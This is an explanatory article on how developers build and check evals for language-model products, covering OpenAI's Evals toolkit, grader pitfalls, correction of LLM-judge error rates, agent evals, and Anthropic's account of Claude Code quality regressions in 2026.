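# "Evals" in AI engineering: OpenAI Evals and the testing of products built on language models

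## OpenAI Evals (2023) and the parts of an eval

In AI engineering, an eval (short for "evaluation") is a repeatable test that gives an AI system an input and scores what it does by a stated rule. Developers write evals for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text (the prompt) and generates text in reply. Developers also write evals for products built on these models, such as a customer-service bot or a tool that turns plain-language questions into database queries. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released Evals, a toolkit for writing such tests.

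An eval has four parts. The input is whatever the system receives. The expected answer states what a good output contains, and a criterion replaces it where no single answer exists. The grader is the rule, program, person or model that compares the output with that answer or criterion. The score summarizes the grades across all inputs, usually as the share that passed. In a minimal example from OpenAI's introductory guide to the toolkit (OpenAI, 2024), the input is a question about the year Obama was first elected, the expected answer is "2008", and the grader is a line of code that checks whether the reply contains "2008". The software developer Simon Willison, describing a home-made eval tool, adds a fifth part, the "config", which is the model together with its instructions and settings. A score applies to the whole config, so a developer who rewrites the instructions has to run the eval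 again.

Ordinary software tests don't work well for language models. A programmer can test a tax calculator by entering fixed figures and checking that the result equals a known sum. But users can type anything into a language model, so no list of test inputs is complete. The model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Many replies may also be acceptable, since two good summaries of a letter need not share a sentence. A conventional test still suits a few properties (OpenAI's example is whether the output parses as valid JSON, a common data format), but for most purposes a developer runs many inputs and measures the success rate. *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, by the software vendor Portkey, recommends running such a test before every release and blocking the release if accuracy drops below a chosen threshold.

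Researchers also use "evals" for benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of tasks for comparing models. Jason Wei uses the word this way in *Successful language model evals*. In AI safety, the word means tests that inform a judgement about whether a model could cause serious harm. Beth Barnes uses it in this sense in her 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*.

### The release beside GPT-4

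OpenAI published the Evals code on 14 March 2023, the day it announced its GPT-4 model. In the announcement, OpenAI said it used the framework to guide the development of its own models and offered it to customers for tracking how their products performed as model versions changed. The release included software for running tests and a public registry of tests to which anyone could propose additions.

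To fill the registry, OpenAI offered GPT-4 access, which developers badly wanted. The early README (the front page of the code repository) in OpenAI's *Evals* promised it "for a limited time" to people who contributed high-quality evals. OpenAI granted access only to the email address on an accepted submission. Contributors placed their data under an open licence, and OpenAI reserved the right to use it to improve its services. The submission form asked for at least 15 examples, including some that a person could do and that GPT-4 or its cheaper predecessor GPT-3.5-Turbo could not. The submitted evals varied widely, and a listing of the registry in Weights & Biases' *Registry Info* includes chess, Caesar ciphers, balancing chemical equations and a Belarusian lexicon.

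If that entry rule leads contributors to pick tasks because a model fails them, a low score on those tasks is partly a result of the selection and doesn't estimate how well the model does everyday work. This hardly matters for finding weaknesses, which is OpenAI's own purpose, but a developer learns little from the score about whether GPT-4 can run a help desk.

### One run, from file to score

A tutorial from August 2024, mlteam-ai's *OpenAI Evals*, shows a complete run on a small scale. The test asks which of two American presidents was born first. It starts with a file of samples in JSONL, a format that holds one record per line. Without its chat formatting, a sample looks like this:

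```
{"input": "Was Abraham Lincoln born before Franklin Pierce? Answer Y or N.", "ideal": "N"}
```

The "input" field holds the prompt, and "ideal" holds the expected answer or a list of acceptable answers. A second file, in the configuration format YAML, registers the eval under the name `older.dev.v0`, specifies the grader (here Match) and points to the file of samples. The name consists of the eval, the portion of the data ("dev", for development) and the version. In its instructions for building an eval, OpenAI asks authors to raise the version number whenever they change the test, so that anyone who reruns a named version on the same model gets similar results.

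Next the developer chooses a completion function, the component that the framework calls to get a reply. It can be the name of a model or the developer's own program, so the same eval can also test a whole product. In the tutorial, one run called the model gpt-4o-mini directly, and another called a small program that first looked up the two birthday records closest to the question and added them to the prompt, which is called retrieval. The command for the direct run was `oaieval gpt-4o-mini older`, with one option limiting it to ten samples and another pointing to the tutorial's own registry folder. The framework sent the ten questions, graded the replies, printed a summary and wrote each exchange to a log file that the developer could read.

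The direct run scored 0.8, or eight right out of ten. With retrieval, the score rose to 1.0. Adding step-by-step reasoning to retrieval left the score at 1.0 but raised usage from 838 to 5,366 tokens, the word fragments by which OpenAI charges.

Ten yes-or-no questions are a small sample, though, and guessing at random would get eight or more right about one time in eighteen. The framework also estimated the statistical error by redrawing the ten results at random many times and measuring how much the average moved. The estimate was 0.13 for the direct run and exactly zero for the perfect ones, because redrawing from ten passes can only produce ten passes. An estimate of zero doesn't guarantee that a system is always right. If the ten questions are a fair sample, a system that is right only 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in eighteen tries.

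### Three string rules and where they go wrong

The run above used the grader called Match, one of the framework's "basic" templates, which compare text by fixed rules. The repository's documentation of its templates defines them as follows, for an output *a* and any accepted answer *b*:

- Match passes the output if *a* starts with *b*.
- Includes passes it if *b* occurs anywhere in *a*.
- FuzzyMatch passes it if *b* occurs in *a*, or *a* occurs in *b*.

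Match tests only whether the output begins with the expected answer, but secondary guides often get this wrong. Tessl's *openai evals* describes it as exact-match scoring, and Portkey reverses the rule, so that the expected answer has to start with the output. In the presidents example, where the expected answer is "N", Match correctly passes the reply "No" but also wrongly passes "Not sure". The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) documents a separate exact-match grader in its testing tool, Inspect, which requires the whole output to equal the target.

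Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?", the expected answer is "Paris", and four runs bring four outputs.

| Output | Correct? | Match | Includes | FuzzyMatch, rule as written | FuzzyMatch, ignoring capitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| paris | yes | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| The capital is Paris | yes | fail | pass | pass | pass |
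| Not Paris | no | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Match is too strict here, since it rejects a lower-case answer and an answer given as a full sentence. It can also be too lenient, since it would pass "Paris is not the capital". Includes wrongly fails "paris" and wrongly passes "Not Paris", and because the two errors cancel out, its score of 0.75 is correct. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the grader worked.

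The two columns for FuzzyMatch differ because the documented rule compares the strings unchanged, while code for fuzzy matching often normalizes them first. The function of that name in llmp, an open-source Python library, converts both strings to lower case and removes punctuation and articles before checking whether either one contains the other. With those changes "paris" passes, but "Not Paris" still passes too. Checking in both directions also means that a fragment such as "is" would pass, because it occurs inside "Paris".

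A developer can fix some of this without changing the grader, by listing more accepted answers or by telling the model to reply with one word, as the presidents test does with "Answer Y or N". With such an instruction, however, the eval measures whether the model follows the format as well as what it knows, and a model that knows the answer but adds a preamble loses the point.

### A model as the grader

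No string rule can decide whether a joke is funny or a summary is fair, so the framework has model-graded templates, in which a language model judges the output. Developers now call this model an LLM (large language model) judge. In OpenAI's example, the system under test writes a joke. The judge then receives the joke, the question of whether it is funny, and an instruction to reason first and finish with yes or no. The joke passes if the judge's text ends in "yes".

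The general template gives the judge the original prompt, the output and, if there is one, a reference answer, and asks it to pick from a fixed set of labels. According to Portkey, the developer can ask for the label alone, the label followed by reasons, or reasons followed by the label. Portkey recommends the last option. A ready-made version for checking facts has five labels: the output contains less than the reference but agrees with it, contains more and agrees, contains the same details, contradicts it, or differs only in ways that do not affect the facts. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, on the Seine" should get the second label and "Not Paris" the fourth. The developer still has to decide which labels count as a pass.

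A capable judge would score the four Paris outputs correctly, but it is also a language model, and OpenAI's guide warns that model grading has an error rate. The guide advises developers to check the grading against human judgement before using it at scale and, ideally, to use a different model from the one under test. The build instructions give a procedure for this check. A person writes down the label the judge should choose for each sample. A "meta-eval" then runs the judge and reports how often it chose that label, a figure that should be close to 1.0.

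OpenAI's worked example shows why this is needed. The framework had gpt-3.5-turbo write SQL database queries for 25 questions from a collection of 194, and a judge compared each query with an expert's. In OpenAI's published log of the run, the judge marked 20 queries correct, a score of 0.8. The log lists only gpt-3.5-turbo, so that model seems to have both written and graded the queries, against the guide's advice.

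At least four of the five queries marked as failures look acceptable. One question asked for professionals who live in Indiana or have performed more than two treatments. The expert combined two lists and the model used a single condition with "or", but both return the same people if identity numbers are unique. For the continent of Anguilla, the model looked up the country code AIA where the expert used the name. To count airlines, the model counted distinct names where the expert counted rows, which gives the same result unless a name appears twice. A fourth query had an unnecessary join that would normally leave the result unchanged. Only the query about republics clearly differs in substance, since it would also count federal republics, and even there the question is ambiguous. Accepting the other four would raise the score from 0.8 to 0.96. Nobody has reread the 20 queries that the judge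 accepted, so the true figure could also be lower than 0.96.

OpenAI's guide attributes several of the failures to minor syntax differences and suggests that model grading might help, although the registry entry shows that a model was already grading the answers. The same entry warns that the judge never runs the SQL and may accept wrong queries or reject correct ones. For this task, it would have been better to run both queries on a test database and compare the rows they return, which requires no judge.

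### Brockman's two remarks

Judging that 0.8 requires reading the five queries, and reading outputs one by one is not glamorous work. In February 2023, the month before the framework came out, OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman said that inspecting data by hand has "probably the highest value-to-prestige ratio of any activity in machine learning" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was talking about data in general and did not mention evals. A high ratio can reflect low prestige, so he was calling the work undervalued, which is a weaker claim than calling it the most valuable.

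In December 2023 Brockman posted a single line saying that evals are enough on their own more often than people expect, and OpenAI put a picture of the post in the repository's README. The line has been widely repeated, but Brockman offered no cases or figures in the post to support it and did not specify what evals are enough for. He wrote "often", not "always", and his claim is no reason to trust an eval that nobody has checked. In the README's text, OpenAI makes the more modest and more easily defended claim that, without evals, it is hard and slow to work out how a new model version will affect a given product.

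### The repository since 2024

As the framework's use widened, its README went from describing a tool for evaluating OpenAI's models to describing one for evaluating language models and systems built on them. By May 2025, when ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the README, OpenAI had stopped accepting evals with custom code but still invited model-graded ones that needed only a YAML file. The index dates the latest change to the code to 18 December 2024. A later listing by Enterprise DNA gives 14 April 2026 as the last update but doesn't describe it, so the code may have changed again, though neither listing suggests much active development.

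The May 2025 README opens by directing readers to a different product with almost the same name, a hosted Evals service in OpenAI's online dashboard. OpenAI scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026, according to its *Working with evals*. Developers download and run the repository's code themselves, so the shutdown does not remove it. Guidance for one product does not always apply to the other. For the hosted service, OpenAI documents a `fuzzy_match` that measures how similar two strings are and passes the output above a threshold set by the developer. The repository's FuzzyMatch instead checks whether one string contains the other, so the same output can pass one test and fail the other.

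## How developers learned to build evals for their own products, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's framework could run a test and compute a score, but each team had to decide what to test. In March 2024 Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps businesses build products on language models, described how one company did this in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024). His example was Lucy, the AI assistant in Rechat, a program that estate agents use to manage contacts, listings and contracts.

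### Lucy and the three levels

Lucy improved quickly at first as the team rewrote its prompts, but progress stalled when Lucy took on more tasks. Fixing one fault produced another, the prompts filled up with special cases, and the team had little except "vibe checks" (informal impressions from trying the product) to tell whether a change had helped. Husain's solution was a system of evals at three levels, with the more costly levels run less often.

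Level 1 consists of assertions, short pieces of code that each check one property of the output and are cheap enough to run on every change. Lucy's listing finder turns a request, such as homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for under $2 million, into a database query. Rechat wrote three test requests, and assertions check that the first returns one listing, the second more than one and the third none. Another assertion searches replies for UUIDs, the internal identifiers of database records, which users should never see. Rechat has hundreds of these tests and adds more as users find new ways to make Lucy fail.

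For the contacts feature, Rechat had a language model write pairs of instructions, such as one to add Emily Johnson with her phone number and another to look up that number. The test runs both and fails unless the database returns exactly one record, so nobody has to write an expected answer. The check is coarse, because a failure doesn't show whether adding the contact or looking it up went wrong, and a contact saved with the wrong number would pass. *AI Evals* (2025–2026), a FAQ that Husain wrote with the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, describes a stricter version, in which code checks that the database has exactly one record with the requested details.

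At Level 2, people and models review traces, the full records of interactions. Husain's team built a viewer that put the trace, the test scenario and links to the customer database on one screen, and a person labelled each example good or bad. An LLM judge can take over some of this work once its verdicts match the person's often enough. On another project, Husain regularly sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 outputs with the judge's verdicts and critiques. The colleague added his own, and Husain revised the judge's prompt so that its assessments would better match the colleague's.

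Level 3 is the A/B test, in which the company gives different groups of real users different versions of the product and compares how the groups behave. Husain reserves it for mature products and significant changes.

He doesn't expect Lucy to pass every test. He argues that the pass rate is a product decision that depends on which failures a company can tolerate. In the FAQ, he and Shankar add that a team that passes 100% of its evals probably isn't testing hard enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative.

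Husain also rejects the ready-made quality scores that many evaluation tools supply, because they don't measure the ways a particular product fails. A reply can read well and still expose a UUID, or tell a customer that an order is cancelled when the cancellation never went through. A good generic score for such a reply creates false confidence. Husain and Shankar do accept these scores for finding traces worth reading.

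The evidence for all this is experience with clients. Husain shows a chart of one Lucy error becoming rarer after the team addressed it, but he offers no comparison with a team that worked differently. He also sells consulting and courses on the subject.

### Error analysis

In 2024, Husain advised anyone who couldn't think of assertions to study their traces. He and Shankar later taught this as the first step and called it error analysis. The developer, ideally with an expert in the product's field, collects about 100 varied traces and reads at least 30 before asking a model for suggestions, because a model's guesses can bias the reader. For each trace, the reader writes a free-form note on what went wrong for the user. Noting the first failure is usually enough, because an early error often causes the later ones. The notes also cover faults outside the model, such as a support bot having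 no way to fetch a tracking link.

The reader then groups the notes into kinds of failure, counts them, and keeps reading until new traces stop changing the list. If 100 traces contain 20 botched handoffs to a human and two formatting slips, the team can start with the handoffs. Many failures need only a bug fix or a clearer prompt, such as one that says users want short replies. The team builds graders last, for important failures that persist. It uses code where a fixed rule can detect the failure and an LLM judge otherwise. For a judge, Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples per kind of failure.

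They want those labels to be pass or fail, not scores from 1 to 5. With scores, two people rarely agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4, reviewers drift to the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision, and detecting a real change takes a larger sample. To track gradual progress, they would split the quality into several yes-or-no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer. Pass-or-fail labels work less well when the product itself has to grade by degree, such as one that sorts hospital patients by urgency.

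Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on their own projects. The figure includes reading data and understanding failures, which most teams would call debugging, so it doesn't mean writing tests takes most of a project.

Interviews from early 2025 suggest that practice was often much less orderly. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve started with vibe checks, and only three actively used LLM judges. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One described a team that got a score of 0.5 for "groundedness" (whether answers rest on the retrieved documents) and had no plan except to watch the trend. Counting specific failures only partly helps. Several participants knew what had gone wrong but couldn't tell whether the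 prompt, the retrieval step or the model had caused the problem.

### Criteria drift

Research supports the advice to read outputs before settling on criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes criteria and writes several candidate graders for each, some in code and some as LLM judges. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the graders that best match those marks.

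The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four graders caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set of graders also rejected 39% of the good descriptions, which is far too many for unattended use. On outputs from 84 medical transcripts, each tool caught a third of the bad ones.

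Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, on a system that picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues used the term "criteria drift" for the way people work out their criteria by grading, even though they need criteria to grade.

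Drift also makes the labels less reliable. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Two others had a rule against hashtags and got the same grader, which checked for the "#" sign. That worked for the participant who wanted "#Nike" written as "Nike", but not for the one who wanted entities from hashtags left out. Grading more outputs could not have fixed this, because the written rule didn't match what the second participant meant.

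The sample was small, and participants had volunteered through a Twitter post about this problem. Forty minutes is also too short to tell whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs.

Later studies have found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people refine a model's scores for résumés, essays, products or patients, and saw them discover criteria as they went. Shankar also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication. A separate project, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), describes experts whose criteria became more detailed as they reviewed them. The experts also found that they disagreed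 with an LLM judge when they compared its scores with a chatbot's replies.

People's opinions of an answer can also change after the conversation ends. In the two-week study in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from language models, and some revised their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) notes that if a team optimizes a system against one round of human ratings, the gains may vanish when people's standards change. These findings don't show how much drift will affect a team's own scores, but they are a good reason to regrade old examples whenever a criterion changes.

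### Checking and correcting an LLM judge

OpenAI's meta-evals measure how often a judge agrees with human labels, but agreement alone can be misleading. If people label 90 of 100 outputs good and 10 bad, a judge that always answers "pass" agrees with them 90% of the time but catches no failures. Husain had used raw agreement in his spreadsheet, where about half the examples were failures, but he warns against it when one label is much more common.

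Two separate rates expose the useless judge. The true-pass rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true-fail rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge above has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. (The abbreviations come from "true positive" and "true negative". Husain and Shankar's FAQ counts an error as the "positive", which swaps the two.)

The rates also allow a correction to the overall score. If a share *θ* of outputs is truly good, the judge passes most of those and wrongly passes some of the rest:

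observed pass rate = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of outputs and has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, the estimated true pass rate is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. In a batch of 1,000, about 857 outputs would be good and 143 bad. The judge would pass about 771 of the good ones and 29 of the bad ones, for a total of 800.

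Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. In 2025, Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the rates above, the raw score is too high for a system that is right less than two-thirds of the time and too low for a better one.

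The correction assumes that the human labels are correct, which criteria drift makes doubtful. It also assumes that the judge does better than chance, meaning that TPR and TNR add up to more than 1. The formula divides by zero for a judge that passes every output. The labelled examples should be independent of the outputs the team is scoring. Most importantly, the judge must make errors at the same rates on both sets. The mix of good and bad outputs can differ between the sets, but the bad outputs must be equally hard to spot in both.

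Sample size also matters. Husain and Shankar suggest testing a judge on 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. If the rates in the example came from 50 of each, and the judge then scored 1,000 outputs, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval from roughly 0.76 to 1.00. Scoring more outputs with the same judge would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the TPR on only 50 passes.

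Comparing two versions of a product is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates could produce a confident result that favoured the wrong model. A team that changes its model therefore needs human labels for the new model's outputs before it trusts a corrected comparison. Even a sound correction fixes only the total and doesn't identify which outputs the judge got wrong.

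### Evals for agents

An agent is a system in which a model works through many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adapts the methods above to such systems. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when each change tends to have a large effect. A mature agent needs more tasks, including harder ones. For each task, the team should write a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is possible.

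Anthropic generally prefers to grade an agent's outcome rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers missed. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should check the database for a reservation. In some tasks, though, the steps do matter. Anthropic's sample task for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, so a correct refund without that step would still be a failure.

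The guide also separates two uses of evals. A capability eval collects tasks the agent often fails, so it starts with a low pass rate and gives the team something to improve. A regression eval collects tasks the agent already handles and should stay near 100%, so a drop signals that something has broken. Tasks can move from the first group to the second as the agent improves. Husain and Shankar's suspicion of perfect scores therefore makes sense for capability evals but not for regression evals.

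Anthropic recommends writing evals for a planned capability before the agent has it. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, arguing that nobody can predict how a language model will fail, but they make an exception for clear constraints such as never mentioning competitors. Both can be right, because a team often knows in advance what counts as success, such as a processed refund, without knowing which errors will be common.

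Because agents behave differently from run to run, the guide uses two measures of repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. At a 75% success rate per trial, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits a coding tool that can propose several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a customer-service agent, which has to be right every time.

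These figures assume that every trial has the same independent 75% chance of success. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 75%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%. Teams therefore need to run each task several times, because they can't derive either measure from the average.

A faulty test may also cause a low score. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, then 95% after repairs to the test and a change of scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Anthropic's guide emphasizes the grading faults, such as a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it required "96.124991…".

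The benchmark team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, shows that the scaffold affected the score more than grading errors did. Replacing the team's standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. The team then checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had wrongly failed and removed one task that had become impossible, which raised the score to 95%. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. The grading errors had gone largely unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

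### Coding agents that write the evals

By 2026 developers could hand much of this work to a coding agent. Anthropic added two commands, `build_eval` and `hill-climb`, to a Claude Code plugin. They help a developer write evals, check the graders and use the evals to improve the product. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying the commands with a colleague on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

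He was impressed by the plugin, which found faults in formatting, voice calls and handoffs to staff, and was better at finding issues in a single pass than any other tool he had seen. His main objection was that Claude listed possible failures and asked the two men to choose one to turn into an eval before they had read any conversations, so they couldn't tell whether it was common or even real. They took the recommended option, the rules for transferring calls. Claude then asked them to check its labels by reading long text files and reporting mistakes in a separate chat, until they had it build a proper review page.

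The resulting grader combined four checks into one verdict, including whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once and whether it talked during the transfer. A fail didn't show which rule the assistant had broken. Husain thought three of the four checks could be done with ordinary code, without an LLM judge.

Such flaws do more harm when an agent improves the product automatically, because the agent will optimize for whatever the grader rewards. When an agent tunes a judge's prompt, Husain and Shankar advise withholding some labelled examples from it to test whether the gains carry over to new cases. This guards against overfitting, but it doesn't help if the team chose the wrong failure to measure.

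Husain held off on using the plugin. He and Shankar offer a competing set of eval instructions for coding agents, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but his complaints are specific enough for other developers to check. The plugin's author told Husain he would revise it in response.

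## The dispute over evals and the closing of OpenAI's platform, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, while Husain and Shankar were teaching their method, other developers argued that most teams could do without evals. They pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's successful coding agent, which they said had none. *Are evals dead?*, a reply from LangWatch, which sells eval tools, calls Claude Code the main example behind the claim that evals are useless.

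### The critics' case

One of the bluntest attacks on evals is *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, by the head of AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell them. Its subtitle is "Most AI teams don't need evals. They need logging, QA, and taste." (QA is quality assurance, the ordinary work of checking a product.) It argues that vendors can't know what a good result looks like in someone else's product, so they sell generic scores such as "correctness" and "toxicity", with a dashboard to display them.

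AgentOps once worked with a consumer-goods company that wanted to survey simulated customers, played by a language model, instead of real ones. Checking the simulation only required asking both groups the same questions and comparing their answers with a standard statistical test, which a spreadsheet could run. That comparison is still an eval, because it is a repeatable test with a stated rule, and the head of AgentOps calls it one. The complaint is about buying evals, and Husain, who also rejects ready-made quality scores, could accept most of it.

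The critics and Husain differ more on whether the work is worth the effort. The AgentOps essay points out that testing an AI video editor means recruiting experienced human editors to rate the results, and that these editors are expensive and disagree about quality. A friend of the essay's author at an AI voice company said that customers complain when the AI performs badly, but that the staff usually notice its limits first.

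Running the tests costs money too. In an older letter, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Andrew Ng worked through an example at $10 per million input tokens. A query of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, but trying 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 test examples costs $200. Prices have changed since, but the cost still grows with the number of ideas and test examples. On many of his projects, development had cost almost nothing until the evals began. A run could take hours, and the scores from an LLM judge were sometimes too noisy to tell whether a change had helped.

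A suite can also run for a year without affecting anything. *Eval Theatre*, a blog post on product management (Steve, 2026), describes dashboards on which a score goes from 0.71 to 0.74 and nobody knows what either number means. Steve would ask the team to name the last release it held back, or the last prompt it reverted, because of an eval. He also proposes a simple check: put a fixed fault back into a test copy of the product and see whether the score moves. He bases his argument on a summer of reading and did not survey teams. He wants to repair evals rather than abandon them.

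Many of the people who recommend evals earn money from them. Husain and Shankar run a paid course, which Willison's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* mentions while praising their advice, and they wrote the book *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026). Every comparison of eval tools that Steve found came from a vendor of one of the tools, and each vendor ranked itself first. AgentOps also has products to sell. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but neither side has offered a comparison of similar teams with and without evals.

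### Shankar's reply

Shankar answered the critics in 2025. She defined evals as any systematic measurement of an application's quality, which needn't involve a test suite or an LLM judge. She also accepted that lighter methods are enough when the model's makers have already tested the task, or when a product's own expert team uses it constantly.

By such a broad definition, it is hard to find a successful product without evals. In July 2026 Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said that a feature reaches the public only if enough Anthropic staff use it and keep using it (Willison 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Tracking that use is systematic measurement, so a team that did nothing else would still count as doing evals. But the critics objected to written test suites and purchased dashboards, and calling usage figures evals doesn't show that anyone needs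 either.

Failures are just as easy to explain away. Ankur Goyal, who heads the eval vendor Braintrust, told the podcaster Aakash that software will often pass its eval "and the product will still suck". He concluded that the product manager should then improve the eval. That is sensible for a single product, but it doesn't work as a general defence of evals. If success without a test suite counts as informal evals, and failure with one counts as bad evals, no outcome could count against evals. LangWatch instead asks whether a team should write its tests down, which is a question that can be answered.

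Shankar's exceptions are more useful than her definition because they could turn out to be wrong. They imply that coding agents can manage with less formal testing than most products. Steve's reasons are that code either works or doesn't, correct answers are easy to get, and the people who build coding agents also use them all day, whereas doctors won't try out a clinical tool between patients. If he is right, a hospital or an airline could learn very little about its own product even from a Claude Code with no evals.

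### Claude Code moves from feedback to evals

The story that Claude Code had no evals was exaggerated, though it had some basis. In Latent Space's interview *Claude Code*, soon after the tool's 2025 launch, its creator Boris Cherny said the team had the agent find relevant code through ordinary searches because this beat a prebuilt index "by a lot". Asked on which benchmark, Cherny said there were some internal ones, "but mostly vibes". He was describing only that design choice.

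According to Anthropic's guide to evals for agents, the team began by revising quickly based on feedback from staff and users. It then added evals, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and later for broader habits such as over-engineering. Thariq Shihipar, who built the tool that lets Claude ask the user a question, told Willison that the team had fewer evals at that time and relied on staff using the product.

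By July 2026 the team had a large collection of evals. Wu said that most of them test whether Claude finishes a fully specified coding task, and that the team was adding evals for behaviour that annoys users, such as telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. The team ranks such complaints and builds evals for them one by one. Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, improved the product. Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

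### The regressions of March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the product, made while the models stayed the same.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. Internal evals had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evals caught none of the three problems.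 That is wrong about the effort change, since the evals did detect a loss and Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind it.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, to save time and cost, but the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage limits faster. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

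On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of evals. On one eval, scores were 3% lower with the limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't say whether this means three percentage points or 3% of the score, or how many tasks the eval had. One bad result among many evals could be chance, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

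Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its evals nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It credits the people who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account describes matching symptoms but doesn't confirm every claim in that audit.

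Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evals on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the product less capable will also get a waiting period and a gradual release. Two other remedies have little to do with evals. More staff will use the exact public version, and Anthropic is improving its automated code review. When it reran that review on the faulty code with enough context, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

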